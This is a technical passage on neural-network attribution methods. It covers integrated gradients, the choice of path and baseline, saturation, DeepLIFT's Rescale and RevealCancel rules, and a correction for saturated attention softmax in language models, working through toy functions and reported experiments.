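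Lerma and Lucas observed that symmetry constrains the path only when two inputs have the same starting value and the same final value. Otherwise the path can curve. They built an example of a curved path, but conceded that it was artificial and saw no reason to prefer it to a straight line.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn later proved four correct versions of the uniqueness claim, each with its own axioms. One uses proportionality, which requires each input's share of the credit to be proportional to its size when the output depends only on the total of the inputs and the baseline is zero. The capped sum depends only on the total, so anyone who accepts this axiom has already decided that two equal, sufficient inputs split the credit equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the axiom looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining networks, and they doubt that any one attribution method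 is best.

### Dividing credit between sufficient causes

In the capped sum, min(1, x1 + x2), both inputs go from 0 to 1, and the output reaches its cap halfway along the path, when each input is 0.5. The slope for each input is 1 before that point and 0 after it, so each input gets 1/2. The smooth OR gives the same result, since at fraction t both slopes are 1 − t, which averages 1/2 over the path. The plain gradient and exact removal of either input both gave these inputs no credit.

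By completeness, the two IG scores sum to the difference between the model's output with both inputs and its output with neither. This difference is the result of a but-for test on both inputs together, and IG divides it between them. The table compares this division with the effect of removing each input alone, using a baseline of (0, 0).

| Function and input | Removing x1 alone | Removing x2 alone | IG for x1 | IG for x2 |
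|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped sum at (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Smooth OR at (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| min(1, 3·x1 + x2) at (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| max(x1, x2) at (1, 0.99) | −0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Plain sum at (1, 1) | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Each input's share shrinks as the number of sufficient inputs grows. If n inputs each suffice in a capped sum, the sum reaches 1 after 1/n of the path, and each input gets 1/n. With 25 such inputs, each scores 0.04. A researcher who keeps only inputs that score above 0.05 will discard all 25 but keep an unrelated input that adds 0.06 to the output. Keeping the top scores until they cover 90 percent of the total would work better, but it would still arbitrarily drop two of the 25.

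Two sufficient causes can get very unequal shares of the credit. In min(1, 3·x1 + x2), either input is enough by itself, since x1 alone brings the sum to 3 and x2 alone brings it to 1. Along the line the sum is 4t, which reaches 1 a quarter of the way. The slopes up to that point are 3 and 1, so the attributions are 3/4 and 1/4. If we replace the 3 with 99, they become 0.99 and 0.01, even though x2 is still enough by itself. IG measures how much each input contributed to the first unit of the sum while both were growing at the same rate, so a low score is not evidence that an input was insufficient.

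IG does worse on the maximum. At (1, 0.99), x1 is the larger input along the entire line, so IG gives it all the credit, as the plain gradient does. With either method, all the credit jumps to x2 when x2 overtakes x1. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that IG can be oversensitive to small input changes when a network contains ReLU or max functions, and this jump is an extreme case.

### The choice of path

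The network runs only on the actual input when it makes the prediction being explained. The researcher constructs the other points along the line, and other paths also connect the baseline to the input.

Suppose we raise x1 from 0 to 1 first and then raise x2. In the capped sum, the output reaches its cap when x1 reaches 1, so x1 gets a score of 1 and x2 gets 0. If we raise x2 first, the scores swap. Both results satisfy completeness. The network received both inputs together, so the order exists only in the path, even though each result looks like preemption, in which the first input to arrive cuts off the other.

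When both causes are necessary, the input that rises first gets less credit. If x1 rises to 1 before x2 starts to rise, the product x1·x2 stays at 0 until x2 rises, then climbs to 1, so x2 gets all the credit. Lerma and Lucas show this geometrically. If we draw the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) inside a square, x1's attribution is the area under the path and x2's is the area above it. A straight path gives each input half the credit, while the curve x2 = x1² gives x1 a third and x2 two thirds.

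One way to avoid choosing an order is to average over all of them, which gives the Shapley value, another method from the theory of cost sharing. For min(1, 3·x1 + x2), whichever input goes first gets all the credit, so each input averages 1/2. Either input alone would have been enough, and an equal split reflects that better than 3/4 and 1/4 does.

The preference is less clear in a case that Sundararajan and colleagues discuss, min(x1, x2) at (1, 3). IG gives all the credit to x1, the input that limits the output, while the Shapley value splits it equally. They call the choice between the two "somewhat subjective". Their more practical objection to the Shapley value is the computation it requires, since n inputs can be raised in n! different orders.

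Later methods adapt the path to the network. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) moves the inputs with small slopes first, to avoid collecting noise from steep regions. Applied strictly to min(1, 3·x1 + x2), this rule would raise x2 first and give it all the credit, reversing IG's ranking. Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, argue that straight lines can produce flawed attributions. They instead use geodesics, the shortest paths under a distance measure that depends on the model.

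*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) also objects that moving every input along a straight line treats the inputs as independent, although in real data some features cause others. The method therefore integrates along causal paths. The path determines which regions of the model's behaviour enter the explanation, as *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) points out, so all these methods can be complete and still disagree.

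### The choice of baseline

The starting point matters at least as much as the route. These are the attributions for the capped sum at (1, 1) along straight lines from different starting points.

| Baseline | IG for x1 | IG for x2 | Output difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| (0, 0.5) | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The baseline (0, 1) changes x1 and leaves x2 at its actual value. This is the ordinary but-for test, and IG fails here under overdetermination, just as exact patching does. The baseline (0.5, 0.5) changes both inputs, but together they are still enough for the full output, so again there is no credit to divide. IG gives credit to redundant causes only if the baseline weakens them all enough to lower the output.

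If the whole line lies in a flat region, every slope along it is zero, so every attribution is zero too, even if the function would respond just outside that region. Smooth networks have the same problem, with tiny slopes instead of zero ones. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, which deals with language models, treats these cases as failures of IG, but they are failures only if we wanted to know about inputs off the line. Completeness requires the scores to sum to zero when both endpoints have the same output.

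Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black baseline for images and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word. They want a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal. A picture subtly altered to fool the network might also score near zero, but its quirks would then show up in the attributions.

With a black baseline, a black pixel in the image gets no credit, because it doesn't differ from the baseline. In Lundstrom and colleagues' example, the black pixels of a blackbird get no credit, however much they helped the network to recognise the bird.

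One remedy, expected gradients, averages the attributions over many baselines drawn from the training data. This removes the dependence on a single arbitrary baseline, but it can bring back the problem of redundancy. Suppose the baselines for the capped sum are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), all equally likely. The last three already contain a sufficient cause and so give no credit, which lowers each input's average from 1/2 to 1/8.

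*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) applies the same kind of integral to routes through a network's neurons and says the baseline determines which counterfactual is measured. The scores explain why the output differs between two images if the baseline is another image, and explain the output itself if the baseline is empty. The paper compares three other baselines with a black one by counting how many of the top 1,000 routes have scores that change sign. With a white baseline, some images dropped out of the comparison because every route scored exactly zero.

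### Saturation along the path

IG was meant to solve saturation by including the part of the line where the output is still rising. But the line also includes the part where the output has stopped rising. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020), Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues measured how much that second part contributes to the attribution.

They took 2,500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, and ran IG on three image classifiers with a zero baseline and 200 steps. They split each line at the first point where the output had completed 90 percent of its total change, and computed attributions for the early and late stretches separately. By completeness, the late attributions sum to 10 percent of the change. If IG worked as people imagined, the individual late attributions would also be small.

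| Classifier | Late stretch as share of the line | Size of late attributions relative to early | Faithfulness: early / late / whole line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 72% | 2.48 | 0.284 / 0.157 / 0.249 |
| ResNet-50 | 62% | 1.77 | 0.171 / 0.088 / 0.146 |
| VGG-19 | 51% | 1.73 | 0.142 / 0.081 / 0.128 |

The late attributions were about twice as large as the early ones, measured by the length of the whole vector of scores. Moving the split to 99 percent of the change reduced the ratio of late to early to between 0.76 and 1.57. Much of the late attributions' size is due to the length of the late stretch, since the individual slopes there were smaller but never vanished.

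The last column comes from removing pixels in order of their attributions. The larger the number, the more damage removing the top pixels did compared with removing the bottom ones. The early stretch did best for all three classifiers. When the late stretch contributes a lot to the attributions, Miglani and colleagues suggest comparing the usual scores with those from the early stretch.

This problem doesn't arise in the toy functions. Once the capped sum reaches its cap, both slopes are exactly zero, so the rest of the line adds nothing to either score. A network's output can also stay level along the line because the slopes of different inputs cancel. For example, when both inputs of x1 − x2 go from 0 to 1, the output stays at 0, but the attributions are 1 and −1. The harm that Miglani and colleagues found comes from slopes that are far from zero and nearly cancel. *Local Additive Feature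 Attribution* instead describes saturation along the path as long stretches of near-zero gradients, which would do little harm beyond wasting steps.

Miglani and colleagues measured logits, the raw scores that a classifier turns into probabilities. Using the probability p instead multiplies the slope through the target's own logit by p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 when p is 0.99. That can reduce the contribution from the late part of the path, but they don't consider it a general solution.

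Walker and colleagues responded in 2023 with integrated decision gradients (IDG), which keeps the whole line but weights each point by g′(t), the rate at which the output is changing there:

IDGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂ᵢF(x′ + t(x − x′)) · g′(t) dt

They also proposed an axiom that a point on the line should contribute to the attributions only if the output is changing there. Most of the weight may fall on a short stretch, so they first run the network along the line to find where the output rises, then place most of the gradient computations there. In one example, 31 of the 50 gradient computations went into the first fifth of the line.

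On 5,000 ImageNet images and three classifiers, IDG beat IG and three other path methods in all twelve comparisons. One test deletes pixels in order from highest attribution to lowest and tracks the network's confidence, so a lower score is better. On ResNet-101, IG scored 0.181, IG restricted to the early stretch of the path scored 0.148, and IDG scored 0.108. In a separate comparison, better placement of the points improved IG only from 0.167 to 0.146, while IDG's weighting with evenly spaced points reached 0.135, so most of the gain did not depend on their placement.

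Sundararajan and colleagues had rejected this kind of test in 2017, since a network's confidence may drop simply because its training images had no holes in them. The results show that IDG ranks pixels well by a common standard, but it is harder to say whether the scores are right.

Weighting the integral in this way can also break completeness, as Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) show in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*. Completeness holds if the weight is 1 wherever the output changes, but IDG's weight is the rate of change itself. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, that rate is 2 on the first half of the line, so IDG gives x a score of 2 for a rise of 1. In the capped sum it gives each input 1 instead of 1/2. Neither function ever decreases, yet in both cases the scores don't add up to the change in output, which contradicts Walker and colleagues' claim that IDG keeps IG's axioms for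 such functions. The ranking of the inputs is unaffected in both examples, so this matters only to someone who wants to read the scores as shares.

The new axiom also faces a more basic objection. For x1 − x2 at (1, 1), the output never changes along the line, so IDG gives both inputs zero credit. But removing either input alone changes the output by 1, so both pass the but-for test, and IG gives them the right scores.

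Martino and Tschiatschek (*FRInGe*, 2026) still list the baseline, the path and saturation among IG's weaknesses, and try to address all three by working backwards from the network's predictions. Their reference is a prediction that gives every class the same probability. They alter the image gradually so that its predictions approach that reference in roughly even steps, which avoids taking most of the steps where the prediction barely changes. On six ImageNet classifiers, the method clearly improved one measure of quality and was only competitive on the others.

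Another option is to remove the network's bias terms, the constants that each layer adds. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) did this to ordinary classifiers in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, with surprisingly little loss of accuracy. In the resulting networks, doubling the input doubles the output. The output therefore rises in a straight line from a zero baseline without saturating, and IG equals the input times the plain gradient, which takes a single backward pass. The capped sum can't occur in such a network because its cap is a constant. But max(x1, x2) can, and at (1, 0.99) all the credit still goes to x1, so IG can miss a redundant cause even when the network doesn't saturate along the path.

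## DeepLIFT: replacing slopes with differences from a reference

Integrated gradients handles a flat region by running the network at many points between the baseline and the input. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) uses only the two endpoints. Shrikumar and colleagues introduced it in 2016, in *Not Just A Black Box*, and revised it in 2017.

The researcher chooses a baseline, called the reference input, and runs the network on it. Each neuron's value in that run is its reference activation. A second run, on the actual input, gives the actual activations. DeepLIFT then works with Δ, each neuron's actual activation minus its reference activation. A neuron with a reference activation of 2 and an actual activation of 5 has a Δ of 3.

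This difference can be large where the slope is zero. In an example from the 2016 paper, a ReLU neuron drops from 2 on the reference input to 0 on the actual input, which lowers the network's output from 0.5 to 0.1. The neuron is off on the actual input, so its slope is zero and the gradient assigns no credit to its two inputs. DeepLIFT divides the 0.4 decrease between them, a third to one and two thirds to the other.

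### Contributions and multipliers

Write C(Δx, Δt) for the contribution of x to a target t, which may be the output or any neuron on the way there. DeepLIFT requires the contributions to add up to the target's difference from its reference:

Σᵢ C(Δxᵢ, Δt) = Δt

Shrikumar and colleagues call this summation-to-delta, and it is the same property as completeness. Dividing a contribution by the difference that produced it gives a multiplier:

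m(Δx, Δt) = C(Δx, Δt) / Δx

A multiplier resembles a slope, except that it covers the whole distance from the reference. Multipliers also combine across layers in the way that slopes do. If inputs xᵢ feed neurons yⱼ, and these feed z, then

m(Δxᵢ, Δz) = Σⱼ m(Δxᵢ, Δyⱼ) · m(Δyⱼ, Δz)

With this chain rule, a researcher only needs a rule for each step. One backward pass then gives the multiplier for every neuron and input.

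When a neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, each input's multiplier is its weight. The neuron then applies a nonlinear function f, such as ReLU, to that sum. Since f has only one input, that input must account for the whole change in f's output, so the multiplier is Δy/Δx, which is called the Rescale rule. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* shows that Rescale is ordinary backpropagation with the slope of each nonlinearity replaced by that ratio.

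The capped sum, min(1, x1 + x2), equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). Here is how it changes from the reference (0, 0) to the input (1, 1).

| Quantity | Reference value | Actual value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum entering the ReLU, 1 − x1 − x2 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| ReLU's output | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Network's output | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ReLU's output changes by −1 and its input by −2, so its multiplier is 1/2. The weights before and after it are both −1, so the multiplier for each input is (−1) · 1/2 · (−1) = 1/2. Each input changes by 1, so its contribution is 1/2, whereas its gradient is 0.

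The smooth OR, x1 + x2 − x1·x2, contains a product, for which the 2016 paper has a separate rule. The multiplier for one factor is the other factor's reference value plus half of that other factor's difference from its reference. At (1, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), this assigns each input 1/2 of the product. Each input also contributes 1 through its linear term, and subtracting its share of the product leaves it with 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, which is half of the output.

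Integrated gradients gave the same scores for both functions. For a single neuron fed directly by the inputs, Rescale always agrees with integrated gradients, because the ratio Δy/Δx is the neuron's average slope along the straight line. In deeper networks the two methods can give different scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists attention and some kinds of normalisation among the cases where they are not equivalent.

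Rescale also divides the credit for min(1, 3·x1 + x2) as unevenly as integrated gradients did, giving 3/4 to x1 and 1/4 to x2, although either input alone is enough to bring the output to 1. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) treats this as a violation of the axiom that two redundant features that always have the same value should typically get equal scores. DeepLIFT instead divides the credit in proportion to their weights. That seems right for a plain weighted sum, where removing the feature with three times the weight changes the output three times as much, but it is harder to defend when removing either feature alone changes nothing.

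### Redundant inputs and the choice of output

Suppose the network outputs the sigmoid of x1 + x2, and both inputs are 0 in the reference, so the reference output is 0.5. If x1 is 100 and x2 stays at 0, the output rises to almost exactly 1, and x1 gets a score of 0.5. If x2 is also 100, the output barely changes, but x1's score halves to 0.25 because it now splits the credit equally with x2, which would have been sufficient on its own.

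To avoid this, Shrikumar and colleagues recommend computing contributions to the sum before the sigmoid. Each input then gets 100, whether or not the other is present. This works because the effect being explained is now the total evidence for an output of 1, instead of how close the output is to 1. It helps only with saturation in the last step, because the inputs to a hidden neuron that levels off still share a fixed amount of credit.

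### Positive and negative contributions

The 2017 paper added a second rule because Rescale can give no credit to an input that the output needed. The example is the minimum of two inputs, built from one ReLU:

min(x1, x2) = x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2)

At (3, 1), with a reference of (0, 0), the ReLU receives 2 and outputs 2, so its multiplier is 1. x1 contributes 3 to that output and x2 contributes −1. The network subtracts the ReLU's output from x1, so x1's total contribution is 3 − 3 = 0 and x2's is 1. DeepLIFT therefore attributes the network's whole output to the smaller input, as integrated gradients does.

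Yet setting either input to 0 would reduce the output to 0. Both inputs pass the but-for test, so this is not overdetermination. The problem arises because x2 cancels part of x1 inside the neuron. Rescale calculates a single multiplier from the net change of 2 and applies it to both the positive and negative parts of that change.

RevealCancel, the second rule, separates the positive contributions to the neuron's input, Δx⁺, from the negative ones, Δx⁻. It measures the effect of the positive part twice, once when it arrives first and once when the negative part is already there, and takes the average:

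Δy⁺ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

Here x⁰ is the reference value of the neuron's input. The formula for Δy⁻ swaps Δx⁺ and Δx⁻. Δy⁺ and Δy⁻ are the Shapley values of two players, one made up of all the positive contributions and the other of all the negative ones. Each part gets its own multiplier, Δy⁺/Δx⁺ or Δy⁻/Δx⁻.

In the example, the positive part is 3 and the negative part is −1. Adding the positive part raises the ReLU's output by 3 if it is added first and by 2 if it is added second, so Δy⁺ is the average, 2.5. Adding the negative part has no effect if it is added first, because the ReLU is already at 0, and lowers the output by 1 if it is added second, so Δy⁻ is −0.5. The contribution of x1 is therefore 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and that of x2 is also 0.5.

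The same cancellation can hide a redundant cause. Consider

y = x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1)

which is the maximum of the two inputs. At (1, 1) the output is 1, and either input alone would produce it. The ReLU receives 0 on the reference input and 0 on the actual input, so Rescale has to divide zero by zero. Shrikumar and colleagues substitute the gradient when a neuron is close to its reference value. As with integrated gradients, the software's choice of slope at zero then gives x1 all the credit, and all of it moves to x2 if x2 rises to 1.01.

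RevealCancel splits the ReLU's input into a positive part of 1 from x2 and a negative part of −1 from x1. The positive part raises the ReLU's output by 1 if it is added first and by 0 if it is added second, so Δy⁺ is the average, 1/2. By the same reasoning, Δy⁻ is −1/2. The score for x1 is therefore 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, and the score for x2 is also 1/2. At x2 = 1.01 the scores barely change, to 0.5 and 0.51.

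RevealCancel gives half the credit to x2, even though its only path to the output is inactive. The formula for y is the same as the preemption model of the broken bottle. If x1 is Suzy's throw and x2 is Billy's, ReLU(x2 − x1) is 1 only when Billy throws and Suzy doesn't, which is the equation for Billy's rock hitting. RevealCancel therefore gives Billy half the credit although his rock hit nothing. Rescale credits only Suzy here, but this result depends on a software convention about the slope of ReLU at zero.

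| Function and input | Exact effect of removing x1, x2 | Rescale | RevealCancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped sum at (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| min(1, 3·x1 + x2) at (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 3/4, 1/4 | 3/4, 1/4 |
| min(x1, x2) at (3, 1) | −1, −1 | 0, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1) at (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The first two rows are the same under both rules because the inputs push the neuron in the same direction. RevealCancel groups contributions by sign and divides each group's credit in proportion to size, so it doesn't correct uneven shares between redundant causes that push the neuron in the same direction. It also has no special rule for a direct effect that cancels an indirect one outside the neuron.

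Separating the two signs may give credit to noise. Some neurons stay off until their input passes a threshold, and anything below the threshold may be noise. While the neuron stays off, Rescale gives its inputs no credit. RevealCancel may give them some, because it computes the effect the positive part would have had without the negative part.

### Digits and DNA

Shrikumar and colleagues tested DeepLIFT in 2017 on a small image network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.2 percent accuracy. They tried to turn one digit into another, for instance an 8 into a 3 or a 6, by erasing pixels. They scored every pixel for both digits, subtracted one score from the other, and erased up to 157 of the highest-ranking pixels, a fifth of the image. They then measured, over 1,000 images, how far the network's log-odds had shifted towards the new digit.

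DeepLIFT with RevealCancel beat the other backpropagation methods, and using Rescale on various layers made it worse. Integrated gradients did about as well as the gradient multiplied by the input, which Shrikumar et al. took as a sign that saturation was uncommon in this network. The experiment is therefore evidence that treating positive and negative contributions separately helps, but it provides little evidence about whether DeepLIFT fixes saturation.

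The DNA experiment used artificial sequences of 200 letters, with up to three planted copies of each of two short patterns, one that the protein GATA1 binds to and one that TAL1 binds to. A quarter of the sequences contained both patterns, a quarter only GATA1's, a quarter only TAL1's, and a quarter neither. One network learned three tasks: predicting whether both patterns were present, whether GATA1's was, and whether TAL1's was.

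The first task needs both patterns, much as the minimum needs both inputs. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and Rescale all sometimes scored a strong TAL1 match at zero or below, even though both patterns were present. Using RevealCancel on the fully connected layer corrected this. The best version combined this with Rescale in the earlier, pattern-detecting layers, where RevealCancel had let noise through.

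Gradient times input has another fault, which appears in neurons with a threshold. A ReLU that subtracts 10 from its input outputs 0 until the input exceeds 10. Just past that point, the output is tiny, but the gradient times input is slightly more than 10. DeepLIFT's score equals the tiny output. In the DNA network, the gradient-based scores jumped at a moderate match strength, so weak matches could look very important.

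When a sequence contained several TAL1 patterns, RevealCancel spread the credit across them, so the scores fell into tiers depending on the number of copies. A researcher comparing scores across sequences could mistake a redundant pattern for a weak one.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) later tested importance scores for internal neurons in the digit network. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, they took the tenth of a layer's neurons whose activations were furthest from their reference values and reset them to those values. They then compared the actual change in output with the change the neurons' scores predicted.

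| Method | Mean error, first layer | Mean error, second layer | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on neurons, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564 s |
| Gradient × difference from reference | 457.3 | 255.3 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 14 s |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale and RevealCancel | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15 s |

In the second layer, the mixture of rules cut the error by 43 percent. Rescale alone was hardly better than the plain gradient, which again suggests that saturation mattered little here. The 2018 paper warns against expecting the gradient to do so well elsewhere. Better batching would also have made integrated gradients faster.

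Despite these results, most software offers only Rescale. According to the documentation in the *DeepLIFT* code repository from Kundaje's laboratory (kundajelab), the popular packages work by overriding gradients, which makes RevealCancel hard to implement. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) compares six packages, of which only the laboratory's own and innsight include RevealCancel. A published result for "DeepLIFT" may therefore be for Rescale alone.

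### Equivalent networks with different scores

DeepLIFT lacks the implementation invariance that integrated gradients has. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) made this objection to the first version of DeepLIFT, and Sundararajan and colleagues developed it in 2017.

Sundararajan and colleagues trace the problem to the chain rule, which they say fails for finite differences. But along a single chain of numbers, ratios of differences multiply correctly because each intermediate difference cancels. The inequality they print to show the failure is therefore an equality whenever its denominators are nonzero. The problem arises when several inputs combine, because their shares of the attribution then depend on where the network applies a nonlinearity to each one's signal.

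Their example is a pair of networks that give the same output for every input. One subtracts 1 from x1 after a ReLU, and the other subtracts it before. The first two rows of this table give the scores for that pair at (3, 1). The last two rows give the scores at (1, 1) for a pair built from the earlier function min(1, 3·x1 + x2). The networks in this second pair give the same output as long as x2 is not negative. The reference is (0, 0) in all four rows.

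| Network | Rescale for x1, x2 | RevealCancel for x1, x2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2)) | 2, −1 | 1.5, −0.5 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − 3·x1 − x2) | 3/4, 1/4 | 3/4, 1/4 |
| 1 − ReLU(ReLU(1 − 3·x1) − x2) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

RevealCancel happens to give the same scores for both networks in the first pair, but neither rule does so for the second pair. In the last network, an extra ReLU removes x1's surplus before the network combines x1 with x2, so the two inputs have equal strength at that point and get equal credit. Integrated gradients gives 3/4 and 1/4 in both cases.

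Shrikumar and colleagues conceded in 2018 that DeepLIFT uses the network's internal structure to assign scores, and that it "may not always be preferred in practice" for that reason. They defended it for its speed and its results. They expected equivalent networks to get only slightly different scores, but the scores can differ greatly when causes are redundant. If we replace the 3 in the table with 99, the scores are 0.99 and 0.01 in one network and still 1/2 each in the other. Whether this matters depends on whether the researcher wants to explain the function or the particular network that computes it.

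### Language models

DeepLIFT's rules suit networks made of weighted sums and nonlinearities that take a single input. Language models also contain attention, which multiplies activations together and uses a softmax, a function that turns a list of scores into weights summing to 1. Both operations take several inputs, so the Rescale rule has no single input difference to divide by.

Software packages handle the multiplications differently. According to kundajelab, Poerner and colleagues (2018) treated one factor as a fixed weight and gave all the credit to the other, while DeepSHAP divides the credit between the two factors. DeepExplain uses ordinary gradients for these steps, so its scores will probably not add up to the output difference.

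Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, compared DeepLIFT with other methods on seven language models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. They ranked the words or word pieces in each prompt by attribution and replaced them one by one with a space. If the ranking is good, replacing the top-ranked ones first should change the output a lot (comprehensiveness), and replacing the bottom-ranked ones first should change it little (sufficiency). Their own method, GIM, modifies how gradients pass through attention, normalisation and products. The scores are averages over the seven models on two of the six datasets, one for fact-checking and one for tweet sentiment.

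| Method | Comprehensiveness, facts / tweets (higher is better) | Sufficiency, facts / tweets (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.34 / 0.46 | 0.58 / 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 / 0.51 | 0.46 / 0.56 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.34 / 0.51 | 0.60 / 0.63 |
| GIM | 0.58 / 0.64 | 0.28 / 0.47 |

On fact-checking, DeepLIFT did no better than the gradient it was meant to improve on. GIM had a small advantage on that dataset because Edin and colleagues had used the dataset and one of the models to choose a GIM setting, but GIM also led clearly on the tweets.

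Results vary a good deal around these averages. On yes-or-no questions with the model Gemma 2B, DeepLIFT scored 0.41 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.09 for the plain gradient. On tweets with Qwen 3B, DeepLIFT had the highest score of any method in the comparison, at 0.75, but the plain gradient scored 0.73 and GIM 0.72.

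## Saturated attention: one dominant token or several redundant ones

DeepLIFT has no settled rule for the softmax, the function that sets how much each token in a prompt contributes to an attention head's output. Gradients can be computed through it, but they are close to zero in two different situations. In the first, one token receives nearly all the attention, although a large enough change to its score would change the output substantially. In the second, several tokens share the attention and carry the same information, so changing any one of them makes almost no difference.

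### Scores, weights and slopes

An attention head computes three lists of numbers at each position in the text: a query, a key and a value. Take the last token of "The Colosseum is in". The head compares that token's query with the key of every token so far, by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. This gives each token an attention score, aⱼ. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

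sⱼ = e^(aⱼ) / Σₖ e^(aₖ)

The head's output is the sum of the tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight. Since the weights have a fixed total, raising one score increases that token's weight and lowers all the others. The quotient rule gives the slopes:

∂sⱼ/∂aⱼ = sⱼ(1 − sⱼ)

∂sₖ/∂aⱼ = −sⱼ·sₖ, for any other token k

Now let gₖ be the slope of the metric with respect to the weight on token k. It measures how much that token's value would help this particular output if the head gave it more weight. By the chain rule, the slope of the metric with respect to the score aⱼ is

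gⱼ·sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) − Σₖ gₖ·sⱼ·sₖ

where the sum covers every token except j. The weights in that sum add up to 1 − sⱼ, so the whole expression equals

sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) · (gⱼ − ḡⱼ)

where ḡⱼ is the average g of the other tokens, weighted by their attention. The factor sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) is how readily the token's weight moves. The difference gⱼ − ḡⱼ, which we can call the contrast, is how much it matters when attention moves from this token to the rest. The slope is close to zero if either one is.

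### One dominant token

Suppose there are two tokens, and the first one's score is 10 higher than the second's. With two tokens, the softmax is a sigmoid of the gap between the scores, so the first token's weight is 0.99995 and sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) is 0.000045. If a patch changes the gap from 10 to −10, the gradient predicts a change in the weight of −20 × 0.000045, about −0.0009. The weight actually falls from 0.99995 to 0.00005, a change of −0.9999.

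| Gap before and after the patch | Exact change in weight | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to −10 | −0.9999 | −0.0009 |
| −10 to 10 | +0.9999 | +0.0009 |
| 1 to 0 | −0.23 | −0.20 |
| 0 to 10 | +0.50 | +2.50 |

In the second row, the gradient also misses a token that the head barely attends to on the clean prompt but would attend to after the patch. In the last row, the slope is steepest, and the estimated change is larger than any possible change in an attention weight.

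The same kind of saturation occurs in 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. The gap is larger than necessary, since a gap of 5 would already give the first token a weight of 0.993. But no other token carries the same information, so the score passes the but-for test and a single exact patch would reveal its effect.

Kramár and colleagues found many such misses in the open language model Pythia-12B. Their clean prompt asked for Barcelona's country, and their corrupted prompt asked for Beijing's. They patched the query, key, value and output of every attention head at every position, ranked these components by their true effects, and compared that ranking with the one from attribution patching. Attribution patching ranked many queries and keys with large effects very low. For many of them, the patch also changed some attention weight by a large amount, as one would expect if saturation caused the error.

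### Recomputing the softmax

Their correction, part of a method called AtP*, calculates the change in the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes afterwards. For a query, the estimate is

Σₖ (sₖ* − sₖ)·gₖ

Here sₖ are the clean weights, and sₖ* are the weights from combining the corrupted query with the clean keys. In the example with a gap of 10, if the first token's value is 1 and the second's is 0, this gives the exact effect, −0.9999.

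Keys are harder because the head uses a token's key at every later position too. The estimate for the key of token t therefore adds up the changes at every position i that uses it:

Σᵢ Σₖ (sᵢₖ* − sᵢₖ)·gᵢₖ

where sᵢₖ* is the weight on token k at position i when only key t has its corrupted value. Done directly, this requires recomputing a full grid of weights for each key, so the work grows with the cube of the prompt's length.

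Kramár and colleagues avoid this with a shortcut. Changing one key changes only one score at each position, and the other tokens keep their weights in the same proportions to one another. The new weight on token t is therefore

sₜ* = sigmoid(log(sₜ/(1 − sₜ)) + Δaₜ)

where Δaₜ is the change in its score. All the other weights follow from this one. The work now grows with the square of the prompt's length, which for 1,024 tokens is about a thousand times less. Correcting every query and key takes less compute than two forward passes, which is under half the cost of attribution patching itself.

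In Pythia-12B, the softmax correction greatly reduced the number of important queries and keys that ranked low. AtP* includes a second change, for effects that cancel, but the softmax correction accounted for most of the improvement on this pair of prompts.

The shortcut also makes it easy to compare the corrected estimate with the original. At any one position, these are the two estimates for changing the key of token t:

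| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Δaₜ · sₜ(1 − sₜ) · (gₜ − ḡₜ) |
| AtP* correction | (sₜ* − sₜ) · (gₜ − ḡₜ) |

The correction replaces the predicted change in the weight with the actual change but leaves the contrast unchanged. If the contrast is zero, the corrected estimate is also zero, however much the weight changes.

### Several tokens with the same information

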